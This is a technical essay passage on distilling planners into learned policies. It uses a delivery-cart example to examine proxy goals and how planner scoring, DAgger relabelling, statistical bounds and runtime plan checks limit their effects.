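The predictive reading suggests a way to measure goal-directedness without inspecting the network's internals. MacDermott and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains that, under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that assuming it optimises that utility predicts its decisions well. The measure is lowest for random choices and highest when the system always takes a uniquely optimal action.

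Suppose, as a simplification, that the cart turns towards the parcel at 90 per cent of junctions with two exits. As with the lamp's glow at the T-junction, giving each exit a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, and giving the turn towards the parcel a probability of 0.9 lowers it to 0.325. The hypothesis that the cart seeks the parcel but sometimes errs therefore improves on guessing by 0.368 per decision. The improvement would be 0.693 if the cart always turned towards the parcel and 0 if it did so half the time.

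In the training buildings, the lamp is always with the parcel, so both goals get the same score. A set of habits that always produced the right turn would also get the full 0.693. The measure can be used to distinguish goal-like behaviour from random behaviour, but it can only separate one goal from another in situations where they lead to different behaviour, and it does not show what is inside the network.

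Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their technical objections is that if a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this with a proof that a system is never goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. But whether a system affects an outcome can depend on how the modeller describes the choices. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such problems would be easy to fix. They also describe a later method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system can do, then checks how far it uses those abilities for the task.

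Their harder objection is that goals can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The cart might be seeking the parcel, anything under a yellow lamp, or a parcel only when it is under a lamp. Engineers can design a building to tell any two of these goals apart, but the list of possible goals is endless. The calculations also become intractable when several agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone.

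They doubt that looking inside a network solves the problem, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. This suggests that goals may not have a standard signature in raw weights. The result is less relevant to the Sokoban work, where researchers read the activity of a particular network and checked their interpretation by altering that activity. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same planning mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

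Rajcic and Søgaard discuss some researchers' reply that these measures are useful in practice despite their imperfect assumptions. They are open to this view, as long as researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. But they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, while conceding that people may later use the agents in ways that today's simulations do not cover.

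The cart's engineers can accept much of this criticism. They need to predict whether the policy will stop at the lamp or at the parcel when the two are apart. They can still do this correctly with a description that depends on the observer's model, and without settling whether the policy really wants the lamp.

### What an inspection would have to find

Engineers could read the planner's cost function to see what it measured, compare its terms and calculate the effect of a change. To get the same information from the policy's weights, they would have to find the quantity the policy uses to rank outcomes, and decoding a route would not be enough.

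The engineers would also need to know what this quantity responds to outside the training buildings. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The cart's network could likewise have used a yellow-sensitive feature to find parcels in every training building. The engineers couldn't tell from the weights alone whether the feature represents lamps or parcels, so they would have to show the network each object without the other and see which activates it.

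Anyone inspecting the network would then need to find the trade-offs, since even changing a wet-floor penalty from 7 to 10 can change the route. They would also need to find how many steps ahead outcomes still count.

The Leela results show that an inspection has to follow the ranking all the way to the action and establish that nothing else overrides it. An engineer who had found only the look-ahead, or only the output that estimates the chance of winning, would have predicted the wrong move in most of the forgotten puzzles. Such an inspection is demanding even for the Sokoban network, which has only about 1.3 million parameters, because 21 of its 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

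Editing the network's weights provides the most convincing check. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one. That edit improved the agent's ability without changing its goal. The corresponding test of the cart's goal would be to find the network's penalty for wet floors, set it to zero, and check whether the cart drives through the puddle while its other choices change only as the engineers had calculated.

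If the policy is a patchwork of separate habits, it may have no single penalty to find. It could avoid puddles through one habit in corridors, another near doors and a third wherever there are cones. The engineers would then have to list the habits and the situations that trigger each one, and edit them one by one.

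## What keeping the planner's cost in use can prevent

Engineers can avoid much of this inspection if they keep the cost function in use. They can let the policy suggest routes for the planner to score, have the planner label the states that the policy reaches, or use the cost function to check the policy's plans while it drives. All three limit the harm a proxy goal can do but use some of the computing time that distillation saves.

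### The policy proposes and the planner chooses

Many robot controllers never switch the planner off. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of them, TD-MPC2, uses its policy. At each step, the planner takes some candidate action sequences from the policy and draws others at random from a bell curve. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus a critic's estimate of the final state's value. It then shifts the bell curve towards the best sequences and draws again. After several rounds, the robot executes the first action of the resulting sequence.

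If the cart worked this way, a policy that pursued lamps could not simply drive it to one, because the planner would score every route by the real cost. But the policy could still fail to propose good routes. Suppose the parcel is again four steps straight ahead and the next spot is wet, but nobody has put out cones. The policy has learned to avoid cones rather than water, so all five routes it proposes begin by driving into the water. The planner predicts this, scores the routes correctly and picks the one with the lowest cost, 16, although going round the water would have a cost of 12. The engineers can at least see that the chosen route's total includes 10 points for water, which a policy acting alone would not show them.

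Adding random candidates helps if there are enough of them. With four directions at each step, there are 4³ = 64 three-step sequences, and only one costs 12. The chance of finding it is 27 per cent with 20 random candidates and 79 per cent with 100. The cart's planner could try all 64, but there are over a million ten-step sequences, and a robot with many joints has far more options at each step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes that TD-MPC2's planner uses many random samples alongside the policy's proposals, and that the random samples help it explore regions the policy doesn't cover.

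Even a small search can improve on the policy. In *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023) trained agents to reach a goal while avoiding a predator. One agent's planner considered only four first moves, all suggested by a network distilled from the agent's past actions. It followed each move for up to four steps, assuming that the agent would then act as the network predicted. This agent reached the goal in 87 per cent of test episodes and died in 12.5 per cent. An agent without a planner reached it in 66 per cent and died in 20.5 per cent, though its results varied widely. The planner agent's remaining deaths may have occurred because the network failed to suggest a better first move, or because the world model, also a trained network, made errors.

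Byravan and colleagues gave a planner proposals from a different task. They used proposals from robots that walked forward for robots learning to reach target poses, and proposals from pose-reaching robots for robots learning to walk backward. The planner had the true reward function throughout, and the researchers gradually phased out the old proposals during training. The robots still learned more slowly and ended with lower scores than robots that started without those proposals. Nothing suggests that the proposals came from a proxy goal, but the results show that unsuitable proposals can hold back a planner that has the right reward.

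### How the policy affects the critic

The policy can also affect the planner's scores. In TD-MPC2, the critic learns to predict the rewards that would follow if the policy took over at the end of the plan. At the cart's junction, an accurate critic predicted a remaining cost of 6 for the longer, dry corridor, which brought its total to 21, compared with 25 for the shorter, wet one. Suppose the policy would dither in the dry corridor, adding 5 to the cost. A critic trained on the policy's driving would then correctly predict 11, raising the total to 26, and the planner would choose the wet corridor even though it would not have dithered in the dry one itself.

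Wang and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's policy did about as well as its planner on a simple simulated walker, but struggled on a running dog and a running humanoid, where the planner did well. They therefore trained the policy to imitate the planner, and it then performed nearly as well without planning. The planner did not improve when the better policy only supplied proposals, but it did when the critic also learned from that policy. On seven difficult tasks, the new system needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a high score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

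In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated the policy's future rewards by 15 per cent on a task with 4 action dimensions and by 2,159 per cent on a humanoid running task with 61. They argue that such errors persist because the planner collects the training data. In their small example, the critic overrates one of two end states. From one starting point, a planner that looks one step ahead always goes to the other end state, which gives a reward of 10, so it never visits the overrated one and the error remains. From the second starting point, the same error leads the planner to the worse end state. An agent that simply followed the critic would have gone to the overrated state and corrected the error at once.

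A planner can therefore perform well in familiar situations while a fault in its critic goes uncorrected. Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising the policy for departing from the planner's recorded actions. They also prove that looking H steps ahead reduces the planner's worst-case dependence on the critic's accuracy to at most γ^(H−1) times what it would be if the planner followed the critic directly. With a three-step horizon and a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%, which is very little protection from a bad critic.

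Boyalakuntla and colleagues argue that bringing the policy closer to the planner fixes only one part of the system. They also changed how the critic learns and how much the planner relies on it. Compared with Lin and colleagues' method, their changes raised average return from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, though both scores remained well below the benchmark's targets of 800 and 700. On running, average return fell from 852 to 658. Results on all three tasks varied widely between training runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the improvement is.

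### The planner labels the policy's own states

If engineers want the speed of a policy that acts alone, they can keep using the planner during training only. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, the procedure that later stopped Samuel and Verma's simulated arm from colliding. It works as follows:

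1. The planner drives, and the engineers train a first policy on its recorded choices.
2. The policy drives, and the engineers record every state it visits.
3. The planner labels each of these states with the action it would have taken.
4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

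The planner can also make some of the decisions in step 2, which keeps an early, poor policy from spending all its time in useless states.

To compare this with plain imitation, let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If a policy disagrees with the planner with probability ε in the states the planner visits, then

J(policy) ≤ J(planner) + T²ε

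The square appears because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can lead to unfamiliar states for the rest of the run. For the best policy that DAgger produces, the bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(planner) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy could achieve on the states visited over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner takes over straight afterwards. The last term does not grow with T. In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, plain imitation could add 10 to the cost. With u = 2, the middle term for DAgger is 0.2. But if a mistake cannot be undone, as when the cart drives down a staircase, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses this advantage. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof makes assumptions about the loss that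 neural networks generally do not meet.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planner as the expert. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly, while the policy received features of the game image. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a plain imitator never learned what to do when right up against one and often got stuck there. Recording more of the planner's games did not help. With DAgger, the policy reached such positions itself, the planner labeled them, and the policy learned to get free. It covered an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

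However, DAgger corrects a proxy only in situations that arise during training. In the cart's training buildings, a lamp-seeking policy takes the planner's action in every state it reaches, so the engineers can run any number of rounds without recording a disagreement. DAgger's bound would be accurate for those buildings, but it would not apply to a building where the lamp and parcel are apart.

If the engineers continued the procedure after deployment, they would get many corrections from the first such building, but only after the cart had gone to the wrong place. That may be acceptable for parcels. For more serious mistakes, they would need to look for these situations beforehand, as minimax-regret training does. The planner's labels also cannot replace information that the policy lacks, as the drone controller in *Aero-VPA* showed.

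Relabelling can take little compute. Wang and colleagues' system replans 20 recorded states at every tenth training update and stores the new labels for later use. Each update uses 256 states, so the system replans about 0.8 per cent of the states it trains on, compared with at least 99 per cent in earlier methods that replan at every update. Its replanning adds 10 to 20 per cent to the training time. Wang and colleagues refresh labels because their planner improves during training. Engineers who edited the cost function would probably want to replan many more states at once.

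### What a bound on the policy's errors guarantees

Engineers can also measure how closely a finished policy matches the planner before they let it act alone. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor. They first designed a planner that keeps the reactor stable and within its limits as long as the coolant flow never differs from the planner's command by more than 0.0051, on a scale from 0 to 2. They then trained a network on 1.6 million of the planner's choices and ran it from random starting points. They counted a run as a success only if the network's command stayed within the permitted error at every step until the reactor reached a region where a simple controller could take over.

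They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the success rate in a random sample is likely to lie from the true rate. If a share m of p runs succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ the true rate is at least

m − √(ln(2/δ) / 2p)

In the test, 99.87 per cent of 34,980 runs succeeded. Subtracting a margin of 0.87 percentage points for sampling error gives 99 per cent confidence that the true success rate is at least 99 per cent. The network takes 3 milliseconds per decision, over 200 times less than the planner's 0.71 seconds, but preparing and testing it took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

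A bound like this limits which goals a policy can act on. In a run where its actions stay within the permitted error, the policy cannot be pursuing a goal that requires larger departures from the planner's actions. It might make smaller departures to serve another goal, but the planner's design allows for these, and the reactor still settles close to its target. The bound does not show what the network represents or how it ranks outcomes.

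The guarantee also applies only to starting situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the cart's engineers run the same number of trials, and the lamp and parcel are apart in one starting situation in 1,000. A policy that seeks lamps but otherwise copies the planner perfectly will fail in about 35 runs. Its success rate of 99.9 per cent gives a lower limit of 99.03 per cent, so it passes. If the lamp and parcel are never apart in the test, it passes with a perfect score. The guarantee would not hold if the engineers then sent the cart to buildings where half of the lamps hang in the wrong place.

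### Checking each plan before acting

A check made during operation covers whatever states the machine meets, so it doesn't depend on a test distribution. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained networks to output a plan of ten actions instead of a single action. At each step, their program simulates the plan and checks that every predicted state stays within the limits. The plan must also end in a region from which a simple backup controller can finish the task.

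The program then compares the plan's predicted cost with that of a fallback, which is the unused part of the last accepted plan followed by one action from the backup controller. If the new plan meets the limits and its predicted cost is no higher than the fallback's, the program carries out the new plan's first action. Otherwise it carries out the fallback's. The full planner never has to run during operation, though engineers may use it to calculate the first safe plan.

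Hose and colleagues prove that this keeps the system within its limits however bad the network is, provided the simulation is exact and the system starts with a safe plan. The predicted cost also falls at every step by at least the cost just incurred, so the total cost of the run can never exceed the predicted cost of the starting plan. A network with a wrong goal could add some unnecessary cost within that bound, but it could not keep the system away from its target forever. The proof covers situations absent from the training data, unlike DAgger's bound and Hertneck and colleagues' test.

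They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a quadcopter flying near a wall:

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, network with check | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions in which the fallback replaced the network's plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time per decision, network with check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time per decision, full planner | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

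On the reactor, almost all the rejected plans failed the cost comparison, although the network alone was nearly always safe. A slight inaccuracy is enough to make a new plan worse than the old one, so these rejections do not mean that the network had a different goal. On the quadcopter, 72.5 per cent of the rejected plans broke a limit on the predicted states, such as by flying into the wall, and 40.6 per cent had a higher cost, with some plans failing both checks.

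With the check, distillation still saves most of the planner's computing time. The check roughly triples the time the quadcopter's network needs for a decision, but the full planner, which started each calculation from scratch, took about 7,500 times as long as the network and check together. The check needs only ten predictions of the next state, compared with about 16 for Yoo and colleagues' small search and 2,500 for Byravan and colleagues' planner, which uses 250 candidates and ten steps. Before the quadcopter's network could be used, however, Hose and colleagues had to calculate 9.6 million planner solutions, which took 4,100 hours of processor time, and then train the network for 37 hours.

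A similar check would often stop the cart from pursuing a lamp. Suppose the parcel is four steps away and the policy plans to drive in the opposite direction. Its plan costs 5 + 6 + 7 = 18, while a fallback that continues to the parcel costs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the check rejects the policy's plan. But Hose and colleagues' full guarantee would not apply to the cart, because its three-step plans usually end in the middle of a corridor, where no simple backup controller is certain to complete the delivery.

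The check also relies on the cost function, the world model and the cart's sensors. If the engineers left staircases out of the cost function, the check will accept a plan that leads down one. If the camera fails to detect a wet floor, the check will predict a cost of 6 for driving through it instead of 16. This is a particular problem when the planner used exact positions available only in a simulator, because a check on the real machine doesn't have them either. Hose and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real system to future work.

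A check with a short horizon can reject a better plan. At the blocked junction, a far-sighted policy might propose the longer, dry corridor, which has a cost of 15 over three steps. If the fallback leads into the shorter corridor, which has a cost of 12, the check will choose the fallback and send the cart towards the water. Adding an accurate critic would correct the costs to 21 for the dry corridor and 25 for the shorter one, but the check would then depend on another trained network.
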